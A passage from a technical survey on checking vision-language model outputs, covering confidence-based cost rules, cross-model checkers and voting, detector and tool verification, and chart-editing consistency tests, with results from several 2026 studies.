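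0.3 × (1 − s)² + 0.7 × s²

This is 0.57 for a score of 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.21 at a score of 0.3. The model can therefore learn to be unsure about such shapes without learning to tell them apart. This doesn't conflict with the information limit, because the score doesn't indicate which shapes are cats.

Adding this penalty raised MOTIVE's average accuracy by only about 0.7 points for each of the three models. Zhu and colleagues report the effect on answers, which does not directly measure calibration. MOTIVE also cannot abstain, so if the third answer fails the check, the program returns it anyway.

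A merge step has more options, since it can leave a claim out. With calibrated confidence, it could also word the claim cautiously ("a dark shape, possibly a cat") or send it to an external verifier. The cost rule for adding claims extends to all four. Suppose an omission costs 1 and a false claim costs 3, as before. Suppose also that a cautious claim costs 1 if it is false and 0.3 if it is true, and that an external check costs 0.5 and always gets the answer right. The expected costs are:

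| Confidence that the claim is true | Add | Add with caution | Omit | Check externally | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Add |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Add with caution |
| 60% | 1.20 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Check externally |
| 20% | 2.40 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Omit |

With these made-up penalties, the program should omit claims that are less than 50% likely to be true, check those from 50% to about 71%, word those from there to about 87% cautiously, and add the rest. Checking would be the best choice over a wider range if the external check carried a smaller penalty, and over a narrower range if the check sometimes made mistakes.

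The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and raw probabilities often aren't, as Qwen3-VL-8B's threshold of 0.9999 in CLOSE showed. A developer would first have to measure, on labelled images, how often claims at each confidence level are true. If only 60% of the claims the model rates at 90% are true, adding one has an expected penalty of 1.20 instead of 0.30, and the program should send it out for checking.

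## Using a different model as the checker

The external check in the previous table never made a mistake, but real checks do. The most convenient external verifier is another vision-language model, which also has blind spots. Its value depends on whether its errors differ from the first model's, not on its overall accuracy. For example, one model may mistake a flowerpot on the windowsill for a cat, while another with a different encoder can detect the pot's straight top edge.

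### Comparing clicks by two models

In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi and colleagues tested this on the 260 clicking tasks described earlier. They compared each click with a second one and raised an alarm if the two points were farther apart than 1.5% of the screenshot's longer side. The second click came either from another call to the same model or from the cheapest of the other models.

GPT-6.1 missed 23 of the 260 targets. Because it usually repeats its errors, a second call raised the alarm on only 4 of them. Gemini 3.8 raised it on 14, although by itself it missed three times as many targets as GPT-6.1. The other models also benefited:

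| Model that clicks | Second model | Errors flagged, by a repeat / by the second model | Tasks flagged, by a repeat / by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 | 17% / 61% | 4.2% / 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 | 36% / 71% | 8.9% / 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% / 52% | 9.6% / 21.5% |

Part of Gemini 3.8's advantage as a checker comes from flagging more tasks. It disagreed with GPT-6.1 on 37 tasks, and GPT-6.1 had been right on 23 of those. A repeated GPT-6.1 call disagreed with the original answer on only 11. When thresholds are set so that each check flags 18 tasks, Gemini 3.8 catches 9 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors and the repeated call catches 6, a difference that could be due to chance.

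A stricter threshold can't make a repeat run of GPT-6.1 as good a check as Gemini 3.8, though. Even at the strictest setting tested, GPT-6.1 had missed at least 7.0% of the targets that the repeat run left unflagged. With Gemini 3.8 as the checker, that figure could fall to between 3% and 4%.

### Disagreement does not identify the error

Two distant clicks can't both hit the same small target, so at least one is wrong. Shi and colleagues derive a similar rule for lists of objects with positions. Suppose an entry counts as correct if it lies within a distance θ of a true object of the same type. Two correct entries for one object are then at most 2θ apart. If a program pairs as many entries of lists A and B as it can within that distance, and U entries remain unpaired, then

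errors in A + errors in B ≥ U

where errors include both false entries and missed objects. Six unpaired entries therefore mean that at least one list has three or more errors. The rule doesn't show which list that is, and two identical wrong lists have no unpaired entries at all.

A program that has to click somewhere must settle the dispute, but a caption merge can leave a disputed detail out. Whether it should depends on how bad a false claim is compared with an omission. If the 37 disputed clicks had been claims in a caption, leaving them all out would have removed 14 false claims and 23 true ones. That would be worthwhile if a false claim were three times as bad as an omission, but not if the two were equally bad.

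### The rescue rate

When an answer is required, the second model must also supply a correct one. Shi and colleagues define the rescue rate φ as the chance that an added answer is right when every earlier answer was wrong. If F is the share of tasks without a correct answer so far, the added answer reduces that share to F × (1 − φ).

A less accurate model can have a higher rescue rate. Suppose model A is right on 90 of 100 tasks. Model B is right on only 70, but these include two of the ten that A missed, so its rescue rate is 20%. A second call to A is right on 90 tasks again, including just one of those ten, for a rescue rate of 10%. The general formula is

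φ = E[J] − Cov(I, J) / (1 − E[I])

where I is 1 if some earlier answer is right and 0 otherwise, and J is the same for the added answer. The covariance measures how much the successes coincide. It is 0.05 for model B, which gives 0.70 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.20, and 0.08 for the repeat, which gives 0.90 − 0.08/0.10 = 0.10.

GPT-6.1 missed 82 targets in the earlier set of 600 zoomed tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 hit 29% of those targets and Gemini 3.8 hit 37%, compared with 18% for a second attempt by GPT-6.1. Gemini 3.8 hit the most even though it missed slightly more targets overall than either of the other models. In 43 tasks, none of the three models clicked correctly.

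### Choosing among three models' clicks

Shi and colleagues built a system to pick the right click from the three:

1. GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 each click on the target, using the two-stage zoom.
2. A program groups clicks that lie within 1.5% of the screenshot's longer side of each other.
3. Gemini 3.8 sees a crop with each click marked and scores how likely it is to be on the target. The highest-scoring click represents its group.
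4. If there is only one group, the program returns its representative. Otherwise Gemini 3.8 compares the representatives in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. A click wins a comparison only if Gemini 3.8 prefers it both times, and the program returns the click with the most wins.

The table divides the misses on the 600 tasks into those where no click was correct and those where the method failed to choose a correct one:

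| Method | Targets missed | No correct click | Correct click not chosen | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1, one attempt | 82 (13.67%) | 82 | 0 | $0.0085 |
| GPT-6.1, three attempts and a vote | 76 (12.67%) | 62 | 14 | $0.0255 |
| Three models and a vote | 74 (12.33%) | 43 | 31 | $0.0205 |
| Three models and scores | 61 (10.17%) | 43 | 18 | $0.0257 |
| Three models, scores and comparisons | 56 (9.33%) | 43 | 13 | $0.0273 |

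A plain vote loses most of the benefit of adding other models. They supplied a correct click for 19 tasks that GPT-6.1 had failed in all three attempts, but the vote lost 17 more correct clicks than before. If only one model finds the target, its click can't win a majority. Using the scores recovered many of these cases. The final comparisons removed another five misses, though that could be due to chance.

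The scorer, Gemini 3.8, missed 14.67% of the targets when it had to find them itself. But when exactly one of two marked clicks was correct, it picked the right one in 86% of comparisons. This may therefore be a visual task where checking a marked point is easier for the model than finding the target.

The three models still sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Their clicks formed a single group on 499 tasks, and 29 of those answers (5.8%) were wrong. Those 29 errors make up more than half of the system's remaining misses.

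More sources also bring diminishing returns. Shi and colleagues added a fourth click from a method that chooses a crop before it clicks. This click was correct on 7 of the 43 tasks where every other click had missed, but total misses fell only from 56 to 54. The extra click made the choice harder, and the system chose correctly on only three of those seven tasks. Used alone, the crop-first method missed 69 targets at less than half the cost of the three-model system. The difference in accuracy between the two could be due to chance.

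### Errors that different models share

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes because they often have similar designs and training data. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families on three sets of image questions. On general questions about photographs, the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Some of this correlation probably comes from the questions themselves, since an ambiguous question is hard for every model.

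Correlation reduces the value of extra votes. If n voters have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.67, five models from the same family count as about 1.4 voters. A different measure, based on the whole pattern of correlations, puts all 17 models at 2.9.

The most accurate model was right but outvoted on 2.5% of the photograph questions. Giving each family a single vote raised accuracy on these questions from 0% to 26%, but lowered it by 1.5 points on a much larger group of easier ones. On TextVQA, where models have to read text in images, a refined version of this method was 0.6 points less accurate than ordinary weighted voting. The models that read text best were all in the Qwen2.5 family, so reducing that family's influence gave less weight to its correct answers as well as its duplicated errors.

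As with the clicks, choosing worked better than voting. Bugaud trained a small classifier to pick an answer based partly on how many models and model families supported it and how accurate they usually were. The classifier beat the weighted vote on all three sets, by 0.6 to 2.5 points.

A checker from a different model family also helps more with some details than with others. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measured how much each model responded when part of the image was blurry. When neither model in a pair responded much, the two tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between two models' sensitivities averaged 0.51 within a family and 0.37 across families. But for questions about whether an object is present, the averages were 0.59 and 0.54, so switching families made little difference.

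Different models often omit the same objects as well. Shi and colleagues looked at objects that GPT-6.1 left out of three lists of the same image. On shop shelves, aerial photographs and scenes with many similar objects, a call to one of the other models found only 0.7% to 9% of them. On document pages it found 18% to 26%.

### Three agents from one model

Some systems are described as having several checking agents but use only one model. In *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B solves visual questions step by step, proposing three continuations at each step. The same model also serves as three checkers, each with a different prompt. One scores whether the image supports each continuation, another whether it follows logically, and the third whether it is relevant.

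A plain average treats scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 the same as scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. VERDICT separates them by moving each checker's score towards the others:

adjusted score = (average of the other adjusted scores + λ × own score) / (1 + λ)

A higher λ keeps a checker's adjusted score closer to its original score. λ is 1.5 for the visual checker, 1.0 for the logical checker and 0.8 for the relevance checker. The program accepts a continuation if the mean of the adjusted scores is above 0.6 and their average distance from that mean is below 0.1. If the logical checker gave the 0.3, the uneven scores become about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. Their average distance from the mean is 0.11, so the program rejects that continuation and accepts the one with three equal scores.

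VERDICT raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 66.3% to 70.2%, and took 3.8 times as long when its calls ran one after another. Choosing the continuation with the highest average score reached 68.7%, so the treatment of disagreement accounts for less than half of the gain. Disagreement was only a moderate sign of error. Given one continuation from a wrong solution and one from a right solution, the checkers disagreed more about the one from the wrong solution about 65% of the time.

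The three checkers apply different criteria, but they miss the same errors the solver does. If the visual checker accepts a misperceived object, the other two have no basis for rejecting it. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when all the checkers are confidently wrong, but they don't measure how often this happens.

The Qwen checkers also judged reasoning by three other model families. On a set of 3D spatial questions, this raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4.0 points, compared with 2.9 when Qwen checked its own reasoning. The result doesn't clearly show that a different model was the better checker, though the comparison is rough because the solvers differ too.

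### Merging captions from three models

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MHPR*, a benchmark about people in images, use a caption merge that draws on three separate models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL3-78B and Llama 4 Maverick each describe the image, and the merge then has three stages:

1. **Compare:** a language model sorts the captions' contents into fixed attributes, such as clothing, accessories and actions. It marks each attribute as agreed, contradictory or missing from some captions.
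2. **Vote:** for contradictory and missing attributes, the model prefers the majority's version. If the captions still disagree, its instructions are to rely on the image. It gives each decision a confidence score, and the program can send uncertain ones to a person.
3. **Mix:** the model rewrites the Qwen caption with the chosen values.

Unlike ReflectCAP, this merge can correct its base caption. If the Qwen caption mentions two people and a blue bicycle, while the other two mention three people and a green bicycle, the merged caption should have three people and a green bicycle. But if all three models make the same error, the merge treats it as agreement and doesn't put it to a vote. The models also aren't fully independent, since InternVL3-78B is built on a Qwen2.5 language model.

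The voting model may also be unable to see the image. The paper includes the image in the voting prompt, but names Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, as the model for all three stages. If that is correct, the merge step can't resolve a three-way disagreement by looking at the image.

Wang and colleagues use the merged captions to generate training questions, and training on these questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the benchmark from 79.3% to 81.4%. This suggests that the data is useful, but it doesn't measure how many false details the merge removes, because they don't score the captions themselves.

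### Separate checkers for sound and video

Different models can also check the parts of the input they handle best. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Audiovisual Video Captioning*, do this for videos with sound. Gemini 3 Pro writes a detailed first description with timestamps, and three checkers look for errors and omissions:

- Gemini 3 Pro checks speech and other sounds against the audio track alone.
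- Doubao-1.8, a model from ByteDance, checks objects and movements against the silent video.
- Gemini 3 Flash goes through the video in two-second clips, checking which person or object makes each sound and whether the events are in the right order.

Gemini 3 Pro then writes the corrected caption from the description and the checkers' reports. Zhao and colleagues chose Doubao for the silent video because they found that Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated heavily without sound.

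The full procedure scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro alone on 20 clips with human-corrected descriptions. The score rose from 77.7 to 84.4 for visual content and from 78.5 to 92.0 for audio. The larger gain was in audio, where the checker was the same model that had written the description. Giving the checker the audio track separately may have helped as much as using a different model would have.

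An experiment with training data suggests the opposite. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller captioning model on descriptions from different versions of the procedure. Adding the Doubao checker to the procedure raised the model's visual score by 8.7 points, and adding the audio checker raised its audio score by 3.9. Neither experiment tried Gemini 3 Pro as the visual checker, so the benefit of switching models is unknown.

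The full procedure uses about 22,000 tokens for ten seconds of video, six times as many as the first description alone. The short clips account for the largest share.

### When a weak checker removes true details

A second model does the most damage when a program automatically deletes whatever that model fails to confirm. Shi and colleagues tested several methods of combining object lists from different models. For each of six image collections, they took the method that had worked best on the other five and compared its results with a single list from one model, using both the number of errors and F1.

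The combination was significantly better than the single list in 20 of 24 cases, and never significantly worse, when the single list didn't come from the strongest model for that collection and measure. When the single list came from the strongest model, the combination was significantly better in only 2 of 12 cases and significantly worse in 5. On photographs with many similar objects, for example, keeping only the objects that two models agreed on produced 58% more errors than using GPT-6.1's list alone.

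Weak checkers can also lead to worse choices between alternatives. When Sinha and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter checkers with 2-billion-parameter ones, choosing the continuation with the highest average score made answers to the 3D spatial questions 1.65 points less accurate than using no checker. VERDICT limited the loss to 0.44 points.

Shi and colleagues therefore recommend the disagreement alarm whenever a second model is available, but recommend deletion only after testing it on labelled images or similar tasks. In a caption merge, a checker that can't make out small objects might reject the open window upstairs along with the invented cat. Letting it answer "can't tell" would protect the window, if it gives that answer when it should.

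## Checking with detectors, text readers, code and altered images

Some checks on a caption use specialized tools instead of a second general model. An object detector returns labeled boxes, a text reader returns the characters it finds, and a program can count or compare the results. These tools also make mistakes, but each does a narrow job, and a developer can measure how well.

### Looking for each object

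A system from 2024 shows the basic design. Ge, Zeng and colleagues, in *Visual Fact Checker*, have two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Kosmos-2, describe an image. The rest takes four steps:

1. A text-only language model merges the two descriptions.
2. It lists every object in the merged caption that a detector could find.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any object name, looks for each one.
4. The language model edits the caption to fit the results.

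The editing rules correct only invented objects and counts that are too high. If the detector finds an object, the language model keeps everything the caption says about it, including its colour, shape and action. If the detector doesn't find the object, the language model removes it. The language model may lower a number when the detector finds fewer objects than the caption mentions, but never raise one. In the earlier example of the house, these rules would delete the invented cat on the windowsill. They would keep the blue bicycle and the two people on the bench, because the detector finds a bicycle and at least two people.

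One of their examples shows a banana tree in a yard. Kosmos-2 described the yard as full of objects, including a car, a truck and a bicycle, with several other banana trees behind. The system removed the vehicles and all but one of the other trees from the final caption, but kept the claim that the yard is "filled with various objects".

Ge and colleagues measured the effect with CLIP-Score, which converts the image and the caption into lists of numbers and compares them. The detector check raised the average score from 32.41 to 32.90 on 5,000 photographs. For pictures of 3D objects, where colour and shape matter more, they replaced the detector with up to five questions about the draft, and the score rose more, from 32.71 to 34.01. But LLaVA-1.5 answered those questions and had also written one of the two drafts, so that version is partly self-verification. CLIP-Score doesn't count errors,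 so neither gain measures how many false claims the checks removed.

### Redrawing the image from its caption

Ge and colleagues also compare the original image with a new one made from the caption. An image generator draws a picture from the text alone, and an encoder converts both pictures into lists of numbers, I and I′. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

score = (I · I′) / (‖I‖ × ‖I′‖)

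A hallucination should become visible in a picture generated from the model's description. When LLaVA-1.5 wrongly mentioned several people in the background, for example, the generator drew them.

Visual Fact Checker averaged 73.61 on this score (multiplied by 100), close to Kosmos-2 at 73.28 and LLaVA-1.5 at 73.24. The human captions that came with the photographs averaged only 71.21. Those captions are usually one short sentence, so the generator had to invent most of the scene. The score therefore penalises omissions as well as errors, and a developer can't tell from the score alone which of the two lowered it.

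Small errors are also hard to detect by redrawing the image. A generator given "a dog lies on the steps" must fill in the breed, the look of the steps and the camera angle, which may change the picture more than a wrong detail does. Ge and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that such scores may be poorly suited to comparing two images. Redrawing can help compare captioning systems over thousands of images, but it is a poor way to decide whether one claim belongs in a merged caption.

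### Which claims a tool can check

Other systems check more than whether objects are present. UniHD, for example, splits a text into claims and sends each to a suitable tool, such as a detector or a text reader. How much this can help depends on the kinds of errors captions contain.

Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025), in *ZINA*, had people mark the errors in about 6,900 descriptions by twelve models and sort them into six types. The table pairs the shares for GPT-4o, by now an old model, with the tools that seem to suit each type:

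| Type of error | Share of GPT-4o's errors | Possible check | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 35% | Measure the colour of the object's pixels | Material, fine texture, coloured light |
| Object | 30% | Object detector | Small or half-hidden objects |
| Text | 12% | Text reader | Blurred or decorative lettering |
| Number | 10% | Detector, with a program to count the boxes | Overlapping objects |
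| Relation | 8% | Compare positions or estimated depths | Actions, glances |
| Named person or place | 5% | Look the name up | Faces and places without a label |

Well-established tools exist for checking objects, text and numbers, which account for about 52% of GPT-4o's errors and a similar share for the two Qwen2.5-VL models in the same comparison. Attributes are the largest group of errors for GPT-4o and have the weakest tools. A program can check whether a bicycle's pixels are green, though a green awning above a white bicycle could mislead it. There is no comparably direct way to measure whether something is painted metal or plastic, or linen or cotton. Claims about materials need to be checked by a specialised model or a person, or worded more cautiously.

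The table excludes descriptions of mood. One of Ge and colleagues' final captions describes a Canadian flag as "infusing a sense of national pride into the area". A detector can confirm the flag, but nothing in the image can be measured to confirm the pride. A merge step that aims for accuracy should leave such phrases out.

Wada and colleagues also warn that detectors and text readers often make errors of their own. They used detailed human captions, not these tools, as the reference for their test.

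### An exact tool for finding positions

More recent systems let the model decide when to call a tool. In *AdaReasoner*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps when the tool is perfect. They asked whether a given path was safe on computer-drawn maps of a frozen lake with holes in the ice. Their pointing tool takes a description such as "the start point" and returns its coordinates. It found the start on every map, while the best of four Qwen2.5-VL models found it half the time.

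They then gave the models help without any further training. In one version, a program drew the path on the map as a red line. In another, the prompt included the pointing tool's coordinates. All figures are percentages:

| Model size | Start found without the tool | Safety judged correctly, no help | With the path drawn | With the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 2.5 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 49.1 |
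| 7 billion | 47.0 | 50.9 | 57.7 | 57.9 |
| 32 billion | 6.5 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 87.9 |
| 72 billion | 50.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 87.5 |

Without help, all four models did little better than guessing. The coordinates raised the two larger models to almost 88%, so finding positions had been their main difficulty. The smallest model got slightly worse with the coordinates. As in the medical experiment with boxes, an exact measurement didn't guarantee the right conclusion. A program is a safer choice than a small model for comparing two numbers.

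Training closed much of the remaining gap. After learning to use the tools, the 7-billion-parameter model judged 94.2% of the paths correctly, but it scored only 44.8% when it had to find safe paths itself. That score rose to 96.3% when Song and colleagues added a path-finding program to the tools during training.

Calling an unsuitable tool can lower a model's accuracy. When Song and colleagues made the path-finding program available only after training, the model also called it for questions about whether a path was safe, which the program does not help answer. Accuracy on those questions fell from 94.2% to 80.0%. When the program was available during training, the model learned not to call it for such questions and reached 99.2%.

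The benefit is also smaller on ordinary photographs. On V\*, which asks about small details in large pictures, giving tools to models that had not been trained to use them lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 66.0% for the largest Qwen2.5-VL model and from 74.9% to 70.2% for GPT-5. The general version of AdaReasoner, which was trained to use tools on several tasks, scored 70.7%, compared with 63.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model it started from. That gain is useful but much smaller than the one on the frozen lake, where a tool could give an exact answer.

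### When the tool is wrong

A detector may return the wrong object, or nothing. *Think, Look, and Revise* (Cheng, Goel and Bilen, 2026) trains a model to allow for such failures. The system, ReVISE, can call an object detector, a zoom tool, an edge detector and a depth estimator. In one example, the question concerns a dark cave photo on a wall, but the detector puts its box around a different photo. The model identifies the mismatch, calls the detector again with a more precise description and gets the right box.

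The first stage of training uses about 4,000 worked examples. In some, the model confirms a correct tool result. In others, it repeats the call with a better query, or rejects the result and relies on its own view of the image. In the rest, it checks its own answers without tools.

In the second stage, the model practises on about 50,000 questions and earns rewards for right answers, accurate boxes and self-correction. For self-correction, a response containing "re-examine" gains a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. The model can therefore earn the point on an easy question where nothing needed correcting.

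The table compares four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on tests of counting and spatial perception. ReVPT is an earlier system that was trained with tools but without explicit examples of correcting them.

| Version | CountBench | CV-Bench | BLINK-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.5% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Trained without tools | 86.9% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| ReVPT | 88.9% | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| ReVISE | 92.9% | 86.2% | 64.0% |

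The version without tools achieved most of the improvement over the untrained model. ReVISE scored 3 to 6 points higher than that version and 2 to 4 points higher than ReVPT. ReVISE and ReVPT also differ in their rewards and examples, so learning to distrust tools may account for only part of the gap between them.

Training a model with a reward based on inaccurate boxes can be worse than training it without any reward for boxes. Cheng and colleagues randomly shifted the reference boxes used for the accuracy reward in training. Shifts of about 5% of a box's size lowered the average score of the smaller, 3-billion-parameter version by 0.6 points. Shifts of about 10% lowered it by 3.7 points, to below the score without any reward for boxes.

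#### Who decides when model and tool disagree

In ReVISE, the model compares the tool's output with its own perception and decides which to believe. This works when the model can see that the tool's box is around the wrong photo. But if the model mistakes a flowerpot for a cat and the detector finds no cat, the model may conclude that the detector missed it, and so reject the check because of the same error the check was meant to catch. Cheng and colleagues report that the model doesn't recover from every tool failure, partly because it lacks the visual evidence to judge the tool in cluttered or blurry regions.

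Some tool errors are obvious without looking at the image. The prompt that Cheng and colleagues used to create their examples mentions a box that covers the whole picture, which means the detector failed to isolate the object. A program can check for this error, and for a "hat" box that is larger than the box for the person wearing the hat.

For other disputes, a developer can use labelled images to test which side is usually right for each kind of claim. Suppose the detector is right in 80 of 100 disputes about whether an object is present. A program that always follows the detector makes 20 mistakes. Letting the model settle these disputes is worthwhile only if it makes fewer than 20, and a model that always keeps its original answer would make 80. In disputes about colour, the model could easily be right more often than the detector.

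### Locking facts during a merge

A merge can also apply fixed rules to each proposed change. In *StateBridge*, Kyem, Dzinyela and colleagues (2026) do this for traffic-video captions, which describe a pedestrian and a vehicle in each phase of an encounter. They trained their models on simulated videos and tested them on real ones. When the test data include boxes tracking the pedestrian and vehicle from frame to frame, the system adds summaries of their positions to the prompt.

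For each phase and each road user, one caption is the trusted version and other models offer alternatives. A program scores every version:

score = λ₁ × word overlap + λ₂ × shared four-word sequences + λ₃ × supported facts + λ₄ × length match − penalties

The λs are fixed weights, and the overlap, the shared sequences and the length match all compare a version with the trusted caption. The penalties cover repetition, contradictions, unfinished sentences and impossible combinations of speed and collision. An alternative replaces the trusted caption only if it meets three conditions:

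- its score is high enough compared with that of the trusted caption
- it shares enough words with the trusted caption
- it passes the fact lock, a yes-or-no test that protects details such as clothing, relative position, distance, road and weather

Suppose the trusted caption puts a pedestrian in a black shirt close to the vehicle. A new version could replace it if it described the same pedestrian's walk more clearly, but would fail the lock if it put the pedestrian far away.

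This rule can keep a merge from introducing new errors, but not all the protected facts are measurements. Kyem and colleagues define them as facts supported by prompts, tracks and model outputs. A track can support a position or a movement, but not the colour of a shirt. If a model misread the shirt in the trusted caption, the rule may protect the mistake and reject the correction. The merge by Min and colleagues similarly treats its base caption as the main source of truth.

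With answers to the challenge's multiple-choice questions held constant, the combined score rose only slightly, from 55.33 for the unmerged captions to 55.47. Two of the four caption measures improved and two got worse. All four compare wording with reference captions, so they are weak evidence of whether the captions are accurate. The final system was also more permissive than the name suggests, since it accepted alternatives that scored up to 0.05 below the trusted caption.

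In one published example, the trusted caption ended with "There is an obstacle diagonally to the right", without a full stop. The system deleted these words because they looked like an unfinished phrase, without checking whether there was an obstacle on the road. The caption reads better, but it may have lost a true and important detail.

A lock for photographs could use only measured facts. It would reject "two people" if a reliable detector found three, but it would not check the material of the bench.

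### Altering the image in a known way

Another kind of check changes the image and tests whether the answer changes as it should. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, study this for charts. A common test redraws the same data in another style and checks that the model's answer stays the same. But a model that doubles every value passes, because it doubles them in every style. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore change the data, so that a program can calculate how the answer should change.

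Suppose the true value of a bar is 10. The table shows two faulty readers. In the last two columns, the first number is the reading and the second is what the reader's original answer implies it should be:

| Reader | Original chart | All values tripled | 5 added to all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every value | 20 | 60, expected 60 | 30, expected 25 |
| Adds 7 to every value | 17 | 37, expected 51 | 22, expected 22 |

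Tripling doesn't expose the reader that doubles, because doubling and tripling give the same result in either order. Adding 5 does expose it. Tripling exposes the reader that adds 7, but adding 5 doesn't. In general, an edit can't expose an error if the two commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order.

Let the reader report αa + β when the true value is a. The differences between the actual and the expected reading are

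- after multiplying the data by c: (αca + β) − c(αa + β) = β(1 − c)
- after adding δ: (α(a + δ) + β) − (αa + β + δ) = δ(α − 1)

If c isn't 1 and δ isn't 0, both differences are zero only when β = 0 and α = 1, which describes a perfect reader. The two edits therefore catch every error of this form without requiring the true value.

#### Mixed-up labels

Label errors are harder to detect by editing the image. If a model always confuses bar A with bar B, swapping their labels reveals nothing, because the error and the edit are the same swap. A model can assign six labels to six bars in 720 ways. If the edit swaps two labels, 48 of these raise no alarm, including the correct one. If it moves every label one place along, only 6 raise no alarm. In a test on 150 charts with six labels, swapping two labels raised an alarm on 5.3% of the charts, and moving all six raised one on 44.0%.

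#### Results on stubborn errors

The main test used 900 questions about computer-drawn charts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 97 wrong answers that stayed largely the same when the style changed, so they would have passed the usual consistency test. Multiplying the data exposed 57 of the 64 errors it applied to, adding to the data exposed 48 of 64, and swapping labels exposed only 2 of 31.

Together, the edits caught 53.6% of the 97 errors and wrongly flagged 14% of right answers. At the same false-alarm rate, the model's own word probabilities caught 25.8%. The edits therefore accepted right answers about 1.9 times as often as these persistent wrong ones. That ratio is better than any of the medical self-checks reached, though reading clean charts is an easier task.

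#### Limits of the theory

The guarantee assumes that the model makes the same error on both versions of a chart and that the comparison is exact. The real test tolerates differences of up to 5%. If the true value is 1,000, the doubling reader reports 2,000. When the true value increases by 5, it reports 2,010 instead of the expected 2,005, and the test misses the error because the difference is only 0.25%. The added amount has to be more than about a tenth of the true value to expose this reader. A reader that is always 3% too high would pass both tests, however large the change.

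In 28 of the 97 cases, none of the edits triggered an alarm. Khanbayov and Kurban found that label errors were much harder to catch than numerical ones, as the theory predicts. They also note that a good score doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, and that the method detects errors but doesn't correct them.

The biggest practical limit is that the program needs the data behind the picture. For published charts, Khanbayov and Kurban had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract the data, which worked for 94.8% of the suitable questions, and then redrew the charts. A photograph has no underlying data table, but some edits to it still have predictable effects. Mirroring it should turn "left" into "right" in the caption, and recolouring the bicycle should change the colour given there. But a model that always confuses left and right would also pass the mirror test, just as a model that always mixes up two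 labels would pass a test that swaps them.

### Checking the chicken and the goat

The false claim in the ReflectCAP example, that the chicken is slightly higher than the goat's head, would pass several of these checks. Visual Fact Checker would find a goat and a chicken and keep everything the caption says about them. A redrawn picture would differ from the original in so many ways that a small difference in height would hardly affect the comparison. The image has no text to read, and counting the animals wouldn't reveal the error.

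The most promising check combines a detector with a program that compares positions. Suppose the photograph is 1,000 pixels high and the program measures down from the top edge. The detector places the goat's head between 300 and 420 and the chicken between 350 and 470. Their midpoints are 360 and 410, so the chicken is 50 pixels lower and the program rejects the claim.

This only works if the detector finds the goat's head. If it returns a box around the whole goat, from 300 to 900, the midpoint is at 600. The chicken then seems to be 190 pixels higher, and the program confirms a false claim. A detector can easily make this mistake, as with the wrong photo on the wall. The program could catch it by also requesting a box for the whole goat and checking that the head's box is much smaller.

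The developer also has to decide what "slightly higher" means. The program could compare midpoints, top edges or feet, which can give different results. It also needs a margin for error. If each midpoint may be off by 20 pixels, the difference between them may be off by 40. A measured difference of 50 is then enough to establish which animal is higher, but for a difference of 30 the program should return "can't tell". An animal farther from the camera often appears higher in the picture while standing on the same ground, so if the caption refers to real height, the check also needs an estimate of depth and of the camera's angle.

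Altered images could test whether the model's answer depends on the chicken's height at all. An editing program could move the chicken up and down and ask the same question each time. If the model answers "slightly higher" at every position, the merge should drop the claim. But a model can pass this test and still be wrong about the original image. Suppose it always perceives the chicken 60 pixels too high. In the original, the chicken is 50 pixels lower, but the model sees it as 10 pixels higher. When the program moves the chicken down by 100 pixels, the model correctly answers "lower".
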